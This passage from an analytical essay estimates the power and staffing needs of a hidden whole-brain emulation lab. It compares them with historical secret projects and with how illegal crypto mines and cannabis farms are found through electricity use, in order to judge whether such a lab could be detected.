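Specialised hardware, by contrast, could reduce the power needed. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia, uses chips designed for event-driven neural networks and holds 128 billion synapses. Intel gives its maximum draw as 2.6 kilowatts. About 1,330 such systems would hold 170 trillion synapses and draw 3.5 MW, an eighth of the central estimate. However, the synapses on these chips are simpler than those in the detailed model, and nobody has connected nearly that many systems. An order for them would also be unusual, because almost no one else buys them.

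### What the largest simulation used

Schons considers the Fudan University simulation the nearest anyone has come to a true model of the human brain, which makes it a useful test of these numbers. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that it ran on 14,012 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies only to runs in which the model's neurons fired 30 times a second on average. At 7 times a second, closer to a real brain's rate, one second of brain time took 65 seconds. More firing means more messages between processors, and those messages, along with memory access, took up most of the running time.

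The model was much simpler than the memo's. It used integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, with no learning and no delay as signals travelled along nerve fibres. Its wiring was based on an MRI scan of co-author Jianfeng Feng. The scan showed only how likely one small region was to connect to another, so the team drew the individual connections at random. They tuned the settings on a network of 200 million neurons, then used the same statistical distributions for the large one. The model reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that an MRI scanner measures in a resting brain, with an average correlation of 0.93, though the team had tuned it to those same signals. When they drove its visual area with signals inferred from Feng's scans during a picture-rating task, the correlation across the brain fell to about 0.5.

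The memory figures are more useful here than the correlations. The processors had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would need 0.8 petabytes, which would take 10,000 H100s and 14 MW of power. The memo also arrives at 10,000 chips, but it starts with a detailed model and deletes most of its synapses. This evidence suggests that the simplest model of a whole human brain with all its synapses would need about 10,000 chips, and a more lifelike model would need more.

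Lu and colleagues also found that ten times as many synapses required about nine times the hardware. To reach 170 trillion synapses, they would have needed about 47,000 of their processors. They don't report how much power their machine used. If each processor drew 500 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, the actual machine drew about 7 MW. The larger one would draw 24 MW and still run dozens of times slower than a brain.

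### The load before the first run

A lab has to scan a brain before it can run an emulation. The published scanning plans give no wattage for the microscopes, but 1 kilowatt is a reasonable assumption for each one, including its laser, camera, motorised stage and image-processing computer. The 16,000 scope-years of the cheapest scan would then use about 140 gigawatt-hours in total. That is a steady 16 megawatts if the scan takes one year, 1.6 megawatts if it takes ten, and 0.8 megawatts if it takes twenty. Three or four passes to map more proteins would triple or quadruple these figures, and climate control for the building would add to them. Electron microscopes also need vacuum pumps. If each microscope drew 5 kilowatts, the 19,000 required for a ten-year scan would draw 95 megawatts.

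Processing and storing the images would also take power. A one-year scan at 10-nanometre resolution would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, or 5 terabits after compression, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the lab to process it in an on-site data centre. Storing 20 exabytes of compressed images would take a million 20-terabyte hard disks, which at 8 watts each would draw 8 MW, half as much as the microscopes. Tape uses almost no power while it sits on a shelf, so a lab willing to wait longer to retrieve its data could avoid most of this storage demand.

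The functional model could use far more electricity than the scan. Growing neurons in dishes takes little power, but each molecular simulation that could replace those experiments would take 10,000 to 1 million H100-hours. Ten thousand simulations might do the work of as many as a million real experiments, and would take 100 million to 10 billion H100-hours. Spread over a year, that is a load of 16 MW to 1.6 GW. With present methods, a lab that replaced its benches with computers to be less recognisable would resemble a very large data centre.

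Researchers must also fit the model's settings to recordings from real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much computing this would take because it varies too much with the model and the data. Fitting could take more computing than running the emulation, just as training a machine-learning model often takes more than running it. A lab could rent computers elsewhere for the fitting, or use settings that others had published.

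Running the emulation would soon overtake the scan. At 28 MW, it would use 140 gigawatt-hours in about seven months.

### Would running slowly hide the load?

A lab could use less electricity by running its emulation slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, the arithmetic in the central case would need 50 chips instead of 5,000. The memory requirement would stay the same, because the program still has to keep track of every synapse. If the lab keeps them in the chips' own memory, it still needs 20,000 H100s. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/65 of normal speed or slower and still needed 14,012 processors, because memory determined how many neurons each could take. Chips draw less power when idle, but if an idle chip and its share of the server use a third of their full power, the slow emulation would still draw about 9 MW.

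But a slow emulation doesn't need such fast memory. A lab could use ordinary servers with two terabytes of standard memory each. A thousand of these would hold the central case's 2 petabytes and draw 0.7 MW, at about 700 watts each. The emulation's speed would depend on how quickly the servers can read the data. By the memo's estimate, an event-driven emulation moves at least 10 petabytes per second of brain time, in small scattered pieces that memory transfers inefficiently. A thousand servers might run it at between 1/40 and 1/120 of normal speed. This is a rough calculation and nobody has tried such a setup, but it suggests that running slowly can cut the power draw about forty-fold if the lab chooses suitable hardware.

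Fewer than a hundred large solid-state drives would hold the whole emulation and use a few kilowatts, but reading them would take at least four hours for every second of brain time. At that speed, running one day of the emulation's life would take about 40 years.

Running an emulation slowly can also let a lab spread the hardware across several sites. At normal speed, all the chips have to finish each step together every tenth of a millisecond. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels only 20 kilometres in that time, so in practice the chips have to be in one building. At a hundredth of the speed, each step lasts 10 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,000 kilometres. The lab could then split the emulation between several towns and use a few hundred kilowatts in each, if it could get fast enough connections between them.

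A slower emulation takes longer to do the same work and often uses more energy. At 1/100 speed, the thousand servers would use 70 megajoules for each second of brain time, compared with 28 for the H100s. Eight hours of the emulation's work would take more than a month. Researchers studying how a brain responds to a drug might accept that delay, but a company could not sell the labour, and nobody could hold a conversation with the emulation. The emulation itself would notice nothing unusual, so running slowly wouldn't protect it from mistreatment.

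### The load in the 2040s

These estimates are based on the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s, and by then computers should do much more computing per watt. Even the past rate of improvement is uncertain. Krauss assumed that computing per watt doubled every three years, while Sandberg preferred a 2011 study which found that the energy per operation halved every 1.57 years. After twenty years, 28 MW would fall to about 280 kW at Krauss's rate and about 4 kW at the rate Sandberg preferred, a difference of nearly seventy times.

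More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, has estimated that leading AI chips do about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per watt each year. If that continued for twenty years, efficiency would improve 840-fold and the 28 MW would fall to 33 kW, about as much as 28 American homes use.

But memory determines the size of this machine, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of chips has tripled, while the speed at which memory delivers data has grown only 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. They also report that between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan, arithmetic speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity only 540-fold. The table applies each of these rates to the 28 MW case.

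| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | Load after 10 years | Load after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per watt (AI chips) | 1.40× | 1.0 MW | 33 kW |
| Memory capacity (supercomputers, 2004–2024) | 1.37× | 1.2 MW | 52 kW |
| Memory speed | 1.26× | 2.7 MW | 255 kW |
| Links between chips | 1.18× | 5.2 MW | 970 kW |

Only the first row is a gain per watt. The others describe whole chips or machines, which have also come to draw more power, so the true gains per watt were probably smaller. But chip designers have recently put more effort into memory because AI models need it too. Nvidia's H200, which followed the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory at the same rated 700 watts. Using H200s already cuts the central case from 28 MW to 16 MW. A fair guess for the late 2040s is 50 kW to 1 MW for an emulation running at normal speed with the level of detail the memo assumes. If the emulation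 had to include all synapses, the load would be about twice as high.

Physics would not stop the decline before then. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound called Landauer's limit. If every one of the detailed model's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second erased 64 bits, the minimum power would be less than 3 watts. Sandberg counts only the information that neurons destroy when they fire and calculates a minimum of under a billionth of a watt, though he calls this bound very weak. Engineering or economic limits could easily end the trend earlier. If efficiency stopped improving after ten years, the load would stay in the megawatts.

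Labs might also use efficiency gains to add detail to their models or run more emulations, rather than to reduce their electricity use. Sandberg observed that the world's computing capacity had grown about as fast as its efficiency, which left total energy use roughly unchanged. At 33 kilowatts each, about 840 emulations could run on 28 megawatts.

### Copies need only the running load

Making the first emulation requires the scan, the animal work and the functional model, but copying it requires none of them. The finished emulation, with all its synapses, is a file of about 3.5 petabytes. A thief could carry it away in a van on 175 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, or transfer it over a 100-gigabit connection in a little over three days. The thief would then need computers and a few people able to run the software, but no brain, microscopes or laboratory staff.

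At the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Few thieves could afford that, though a state or a large company could. Renting would at least move the electricity use to someone else's data centre. The slow version on a thousand ordinary servers would be far cheaper, and might suit a thief who wanted to question the emulation or extract what it knew and was willing to wait weeks for an answer.

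By the late 2040s, the same copy might need between 50 kilowatts and 1 megawatt to run at normal speed. A small business could supply the lower amount. An agency that had watched for the first lab's microscopes, staff and purchases would find none of them where the copy was running. The copy would still be just as able to suffer, if emulations can suffer at all.

Exploiting emulations on a large scale, for example by selling their labour, would still create a large electrical load. Each copy changes its own synapses as it learns, so it needs its own memory, and electricity use grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. A thousand copies at 50 kW each would draw 50 MW, but a person who kept one stolen copy might use less power than a supermarket.

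## Have secret projects of this size stayed secret?

Chomanski thought that staff, as well as energy use, might give a hidden lab away, because a project is harder to keep secret the more people it involves. The LessWrong memo estimates that a lab that scanned a human brain in one year would have 1,500 to 4,000 workers. Governments have hidden projects ten or more times as large, at least from the people they most wanted to deceive.

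### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb existed mostly on paper in late 1942. Its workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, nearly four times the peak, because so many workers left and were replaced. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20% a month.

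The Army's main defence was compartmentalisation, which meant giving each worker only the information the job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that employees worked in small teams and could not discuss or inspect other teams' work, and that managers divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could learn much from any one part. They also told manufacturers to make and assemble equipment in different places, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and censors read the mail. Officials told Congress very little, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

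The project still had over 1,500 leaks of classified information, most of them careless talk, according to its official history as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Agents also investigated several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. None of this revealed the project to the public or the enemy. German and Japanese scientists heard rumours of an Allied bomb, but neither country got a spy inside.

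The Manhattan Project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its Manhattan District. Most of the spies who later worked inside the project volunteered out of sympathy with communism, usually without knowing of one another. The department estimates that they brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

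The Manhattan Project's security officers missed the worst of the spying. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that their internal history of 1944 claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information. They learned of the spying at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, only after the war, and even then they did not know of every spy. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, names four wartime spies at the laboratory. The fourth, an Army technician called Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019.

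Los Alamos had a couple of thousand staff at most, a tiny part of the project. The tens of thousands of people at the plants in Tennessee and Washington State didn't know enough to reveal how to build a bomb, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, revealed a good deal of it alone. Stricter limits on sharing information there might have reduced what he knew, but scientists already complained about the existing limits. Leo Szilard told Congress that they had delayed by eighteen months the discovery of a way to produce enough uranium 235. Edward Condon went back to his old employer after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back."

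Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even an AI project with security as tight as at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and rivals would stay close behind. A thief could also take the finished emulation from an emulation project. But a protection agency would gain nothing from a leak to a foreign intelligence service unless that service chose to share it.

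### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in the early 1970s, officially as a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medicines. It was in fact a large part of a programme to make weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The Soviet Union had promised to give up such weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head in 1988, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Some of its sites did make medicines, so staff and visitors had an innocent explanation for the fermenters and caged laboratory animals.

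Western governments suspected the programme existed. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, outside Biopreparat but part of the same weapons programme, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. American intelligence agencies did not believe it, but they had little idea how large the programme was or that a civilian drug organisation ran much of it.

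Britain and the United States found out about the Soviet biological weapons programme from an insider. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and had turned against the work, defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. The two governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States the same year and supplied many of the remaining details.

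The organisation kept its purpose hidden for about fifteen years, with roughly ten times the staff that a one-year brain scan would need. But it operated in a country where people could not travel freely and no newspaper would have printed the story. Pasechnik had to go abroad before he could tell anyone who would act on what he knew. A scientist in a democracy could report a secret project by telephone, although he might have more trouble getting people to believe him.

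### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had worked on the project for about two years with a small team, and the manuscript describing it had ten authors. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had forged the ethical approval, and his university said it had not known about the project.

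Several scientists outside He Jiankui's team knew about the project. He told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy months before the birth. Mello objected in a private email, but neither he nor the others raised the alarm publicly.

He Jiankui intended to reveal the births himself and had hired a publicist. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* published the story first, after finding documents about the study in a Chinese clinical trial registry, where He's team had entered it only weeks earlier. He Jiankui released his own videos about the twins almost at once and defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong three days later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two of his colleagues.

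He wanted credit and kept the secret until the babies had been born, so it would be a stretch to call this a failure of secrecy. An agency that first learned of an emulation in the same way would have missed the scanning, the trial runs and any earlier versions the lab had deleted.

### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to quantify the risk that an insider would reveal a secret. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would require too many participants to stay secret. His formula applies equally well to a hidden lab.

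Let p be the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N people know it and act independently, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last figure as the average number of exposures per year. Assuming that exposures arrive at random at that rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

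L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula has a small flaw. It uses the chance of at least one exposure in a year, which cannot exceed 1, instead of the average number of exposures, which can. It therefore gives a secret at least a 37% chance of surviving any one year, even if a billion people share it. A more direct calculation multiplies the chances of silence across all the people and years, giving L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). For a lab with a few thousand staff and a small p, the two results are almost identical.

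A more serious error affected cases where the number of people changes. The original paper multiplied the current rate of exposure by the whole time elapsed, so that as conspirators died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall. That is impossible, because nobody can take back a secret once it is public. A reader signing as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out three days after publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with a sum over time:

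L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

where N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. With a constant staff, this reduces to the first formula, so his main results stood. He used the corrected version again in Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, with the same low value of p.

Grimes derived that value from three American scandals. For each, he took the number of people involved and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then had reached one half.

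- Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about 6 years. With 30,000 people, p is 4.09 in a million per year.
- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after penicillin had become a known cure. With 6,700 people, p is 4.20 in a million.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI after 6 years. With 500 people, p is 245 in a million.

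The arithmetic is correct, but the highest p is sixty times the lowest. Grimes used the lowest throughout to favor the conspirators.

In a lab of 3,000 people, the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret in a given year is about 1.2% at the lowest p. Over ten years, L = 1 − exp(−0.122), or about 11%. At the highest p, the ten-year chance is more than 99%. The table gives this case and others, with the numbers of people and years chosen for comparison.

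| People | Years | Person-years | Exposure at lowest p | Exposure at highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.2% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 11.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 | 20 | 30,000 | 11.5% | 99.8% |
| 30,000 (about the size of Biopreparat) | 15 | 450,000 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The risk of a leak depends on the number of person-years, so halving the staff and doubling the time makes almost no difference. The tissue work takes the same number of person-years at any pace. A lab that worked slowly to stay hidden would be less conspicuous from outside, but by this formula its workers would be about as likely to give it away.

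Working slowly could raise the risk, because people who leave still know the secret. If the lab of 3,000 replaces a tenth of its staff each year, 6,000 people will know what it does after ten years. The corrected formula then gives a 17% chance of exposure at the lowest p, compared with 11.5% if nobody had left.

### How far to trust the number

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a reply to Grimes, the philosopher Hagen (2022) objects that all three cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, and if there are many, even Grimes's lowest estimate of p may be too high. Grimes concedes that this is possible but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it, since he counted everyone in an institution as a conspirator when only some of them could have known.

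The estimates of p depend heavily on the headcounts. The 30,000 used for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, the same calculation gives a p of 123 in a million. At that rate, a lab whose 3,000 staff all knew its purpose would have about a 95% chance of being exposed within ten years. Grimes's lowest p describes an average employee of a large institution, where most people have nothing to reveal. It would suit a lab that kept its purpose from most of its staff, but would be much too low for a lab where most of them knew.

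The three cases are also an odd set. Tuskegee's doctors published their results in medical journals, so the study was a secret mainly from its subjects. Grimes's formula is about conspirators who talk, but Hagen cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who objects that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst had not taken part in the wrongdoing they revealed. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three worked inside the institutions concerned. But then the number of people who took part matters less than the number who were in a position to find out, and no one has a good way to measure the latter.

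The Manhattan Project casts doubt on a more basic assumption of Grimes's, that one leak is enough to destroy a secret. The project's 1,500 leak cases from September 1943 onwards, spread over two years and its peak staff, come to about 6 per 1,000 workers per year, well over a thousand times Grimes's lowest p. Yet the bomb stayed secret from the public until the Army used it. To expose a secret, a leak has to reach somebody who understands it, believes it and can act on it. Mello understood what He Jiankui had told him, but that did not expose the secret either.

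Grimes acknowledges that he leaves out discovery by outsiders. Spies, inspectors, reporters and neighbours who notice unusual lorry traffic can all find a project even if its staff stay silent. An accident can also draw attention, as the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk did. Including these risks would raise the estimated chance of exposure by an amount that depends on how hard people are looking.

Finally, the formula treats everyone as equally likely to talk, but adding one scientist who is troubled by the work probably raises the risk more than adding a thousand technicians who are bored by it. Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence before he went to Los Alamos. Pasechnik knew more than almost anyone else at Biopreparat and had come to hate the work. A careful recruiter would try to keep such people out, but with bad luck a project could still hire several.

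### Who would know, and who could tell

Chomanski is right that more staff make a secret harder to keep, other things being equal. But the number of staff alone doesn't give an agency good reason to expect that a lab of 3,000 people will be exposed, since the same formula puts the chance anywhere between 11% and near certainty. Knowing how many of the staff understood the lab's purpose would help more.

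An emulation lab might need to tell surprisingly few people what it was doing. Technicians who cut and stain tissue could believe they were helping to make an atlas of the human brain, which would be partly true. Operators could keep the computers running without knowing what was on them. The people who built the functional model and tested the emulation would have to know, but perhaps fifty could do that work. At Grimes's highest estimate of the yearly chance that any one person exposes a secret, fifty people over ten years carry about the same risk, 11.5%, as 3,000 people at his lowest. But those fifty would also deal with the emulation every day. If it talked and asked them to let it go, some of them would have a stronger reason to speak out than anyone at the National Security Agency.

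Whether a project stays secret also depends heavily on who runs the lab. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a survey of ways to enforce a ban on advanced AI research, Scher (2026) distinguishes between secret state projects, established companies and rogue researchers with few resources. He suspects that AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only notable physical traces are chips and data centres. A first emulation would be somewhat easier to detect because it also needs brain-scanning microscopes.

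States have by far the best record of keeping large projects secret. They can vet staff, censor the press, imprison people who talk and supply a cover story that other officials will back. A state running its own emulation lab could also order its protection agency to stay away. Foreign spies and defectors would be the greater threat to its secrecy, so other governments would probably learn of the lab long before the public did.

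A company has fewer of these powers. It can pay people well and sue those who break a contract, but it cannot stop them from resigning or talking to the police, and a rival may hire them for what they know. A company should therefore find it harder than a state to hide a lab of several thousand people. None of the cases here tests this, because all three of Grimes's come from government bodies.

Small groups are unlikely to leak, according to the formula. Even at the highest p, ten people have only a 0.5% chance of exposing a secret within two years. He Jiankui's team was about that size, and its secret came out because he wanted the world to know. A group of ten could not scan a human brain with any method now in prospect, but it could run a stolen emulation, and its members would have no reason to publicize it.

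## Has electricity use exposed hidden activities before?

Police, utilities and intelligence agencies have looked for hidden activities through their electricity use since at least the 1950s. Nobody has tried Chomanski's idea of finding a hidden emulation lab this way, because as far as anyone knows none has existed. The closest parallel is illegal cryptocurrency mining, which is also hidden computing.

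### Stolen power in Malaysia

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new coins. A typical machine draws about 3.3 kilowatts, day and night. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners who steal it, or use subsidised power meant for someone else, can make a profit when miners paying full price would lose money.

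Malaysia allows cryptocurrency mining but not the theft of electricity for it. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 and arrested 629 people. It also reports losses of about $1.1 billion over five years from some 14,000 sites. In May 2026, a deputy energy minister gave a somewhat lower rate of RM700 million (around $170 million) a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

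A utility can find stolen power by comparing meters. Suppose it has a meter on a neighbourhood transformer as well as one at each customer's premises. The unexplained energy over a month is

U = T − M − L

where T is what the transformer delivered, M is the total on the customers' meters and L is what the wires lose as heat. If T is 98,000 kilowatt-hours, M is 60,000 and L is 3,000, then 35,000 are missing. That is a steady 49 kilowatts, or about fifteen mining machines. The gap only narrows the search to the few streets that the transformer serves, and inspectors still have to find the right building.

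This test detects only stolen electricity. A miner who paid for the power would add the same amount to T and to M, so U would stay at zero however many machines were running.

A mine's power use also hardly changes through the day, while homes and shops use more at some hours than at others. *Malezya 2022’den mayıs 2026’ya kadar 75 binden fazla kripto madencilik cihazına*, an article from the Turkish cryptocurrency news site COINTURK, describes Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), as one of the main bodies that detect illegal mines, because the mines' consumption is high and uninterrupted. Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Malaysian teams were flying drones over shops and empty houses to look for unexpected warm spots, while police on the ground carried sensors for irregular power use.

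The public also helps find these mines. The deputy minister appealed to people to report suspicious electricity use, and landlords have a strong reason to do so, because an owner whose name is on the account may be held responsible for electricity a tenant stole. *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* (Yahya, 2026) reports that some owners now face claims from TNB for hundreds of thousands of ringgit. The national totals don't separate mines found through meter data from those reported by neighbours or landlords, so they can't be used to work out how many were found from power data alone.

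They also don't show that the authorities are winning. Recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, a Romanian retelling of a Deutsche Welle investigation. The increase could be due to better detection, more mining, or both. The article also describes a July 2026 raid in the state of Johor, where 71 machines had been running in four rented premises for about a month with their meters bypassed. Detection within about a month is fast compared with the secret projects in the last section. In Thailand, investigators broke up three much larger networks in 2025 and seized more than 6,390 machines. In one operation, they found about 1,900 of these in several warehouses, whose operators had been paying for only a small part of the roughly €575,000 of electricity they used each month.

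### Subsidised power in Iran

Iran licenses cryptocurrency miners, but *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, a news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, cites official figures of 427,000 active machines, more than 95% of them unlicensed, with a combined draw of over 1,400 MW. The head of Tehran province's electricity company said that most illegal miners pose as factories because factories get cheap power. His inspectors had found 104 mines in the province, with 1,465 machines and a total load of 3.4 MW.

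That isn't many. If even a tenth of the country's machines were in Tehran province, the inspectors had found about 3% of them.

The national figure may be wrong. Analysts measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses that all the machines make each second. An exahash is a billion billion guesses. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, a quarterly survey from a mining-services company, Philpot (2026) puts Iran at roughly 9 exahashes a second before American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its grid, and at about 2 afterwards. If 1,400 MW produced only 9 exahashes a second, the average machine used some 155 joules per trillion guesses, about 50% more than models sold in 2016. MEXC cites another estimate in which Iran's share of the world total is several times Philpot's figure, which would fit the official load much better. Either the surveys miss most Iranian mining or officials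 overstate it, and a government that cannot prevent blackouts has a reason to blame miners. In either case, a state with full control of its grid cannot reliably say how much hidden computing is on it.

Iranian utilities also rely heavily on informers. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that the energy ministry was offering rewards for tips. According to ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز*, when Tehran's power distribution company announced the seizure of 110 machines from a commercial unit, its security chief stressed both "smart" monitoring and reports from citizens. He said technical checks had shown that mining equipment was operating there, and police then got a court order and went in.

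The sites in both countries are small enough to be relevant to emulation. The table's figures are based on an assumed 3.3 kilowatts for each Malaysian machine and the official load for Tehran province.

| Find | Average number of machines | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian raids, 2022 to May 2026 | 25 per raid | 80 kW |
| Johor, July 2026 | 18 per site | 60 kW |
| Tehran province | 14 per site | 32 kW |

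A single emulation running at normal speed in the late 2040s might draw between 50 kilowatts and 1 megawatt. Inspectors can find loads of about 50 kilowatts, at least when the electricity is stolen or the user has no legitimate reason to draw so much.

### Mining in China after the ban

China had about half of the world's bitcoin mining in early 2021. The government banned it that June, and the country's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.29% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) says it is unlikely that anyone could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. It suggests that a good part of the industry had kept running, hidden its location behind foreign proxy servers during the crackdown, and then become less careful about hiding. In January 2022 China's share was still 21.11%, second only to the United States.

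According to the Cambridge researchers, the miners avoided the authorities mainly by using off-grid electricity and by splitting their operations into small sites far apart. Fortune (2022) reports that Beijing planned to check whether schools, hospitals and other public bodies with subsidised power were mining. That check would have missed anyone whose power never passed through the state's meters.

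Philpot estimates that China still has 12.2% of the world's hashrate five years after the ban, or about 115 exahashes a second. Current machines use roughly 20 to 30 joules per trillion hashes, so this would take 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts. The central estimate for running one human emulation on today's chips is 28 MW. If Philpot is right, one of the world's most watchful governments has failed to eliminate a load around a hundred times as large, though that load is scattered over many sites. Enforcement still has some effect. ForkLog reports that analysts linked a fall from 125 to 120 exahashes a second in early 2026 to raids in the Xinjiang region the previous December.

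These numbers come from a survey, not from power data. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the survey, which Philpot reports on, combines information from mining pools, machine sales and the software installed on the machines. Most miners join a pool, which shares out the income, so they must stay in constant contact with an outside organisation that can count them. An emulation lab would have no such link, so if electricity monitoring missed it, there might be no other data to reveal it.

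### Indoor cannabis farms

Police looked for indoor cannabis growers by their electricity use long before bitcoin existed. Growers hang powerful lamps over their plants and run them for 12 to 18 hours a day. Twenty one-kilowatt lamps running for 12 hours a day use 240 kilowatt-hours daily, about eight times as much as an average American home. The lamps also produce heat, which growers have to release through the roof or a vent.

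Investigators can therefore ask the utility for billing records and compare a suspect's use with that of similar homes, or point a thermal camera at the building. Unlike the transformer test, billing records can expose a grower who pays for every kilowatt-hour, because a house that uses as much electricity as eight houses stands out. But heated swimming pools and hot tubs can also cause high use. In 2006 the Canadian province of British Columbia let cities obtain the addresses of homes using more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day and send in electrical safety inspectors, and the city of Surrey used this power to look for cannabis farms. The province's appeal court ruled in 2010 that the inspectors could not enter without a warrant.

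Heat is no better at showing what produced it. In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, expecting to find cannabis. People had been visiting at all hours, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a considerable heat source. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with electricity stolen from the mains. A sergeant said it was the second such mine the force had found.

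Police find some cannabis farms without power data. In January 2021 the City of London Police found 826 plants in an office building near the Bank of England after people reported the smell. Computers don't give off a similar smell, although their fans can be loud enough to annoy neighbours.

### What American courts allow

The leading case on thermal cameras, *Kyllo v. United States*, concerned a man who grew cannabis at home. In January 1992, a federal agent who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing the plant at his home in Florence, Oregon, scanned the building from a car at about three in the morning. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

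In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the scan was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The majority held that the government normally needs a warrant if it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. The scan counted as a search even though the camera detected only heat leaving the walls.

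The ruling would protect a covert lab less than it protected Kyllo, because it concerns homes. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the same court had let the government photograph an industrial plant from an aeroplane without a warrant. The ruling also covers only technology that is not in general public use, and anyone can now buy a drone with a thermal camera. Courts might one day decide that such cameras are in general use, though the *Kyllo* majority plainly cared most about the privacy of the home.

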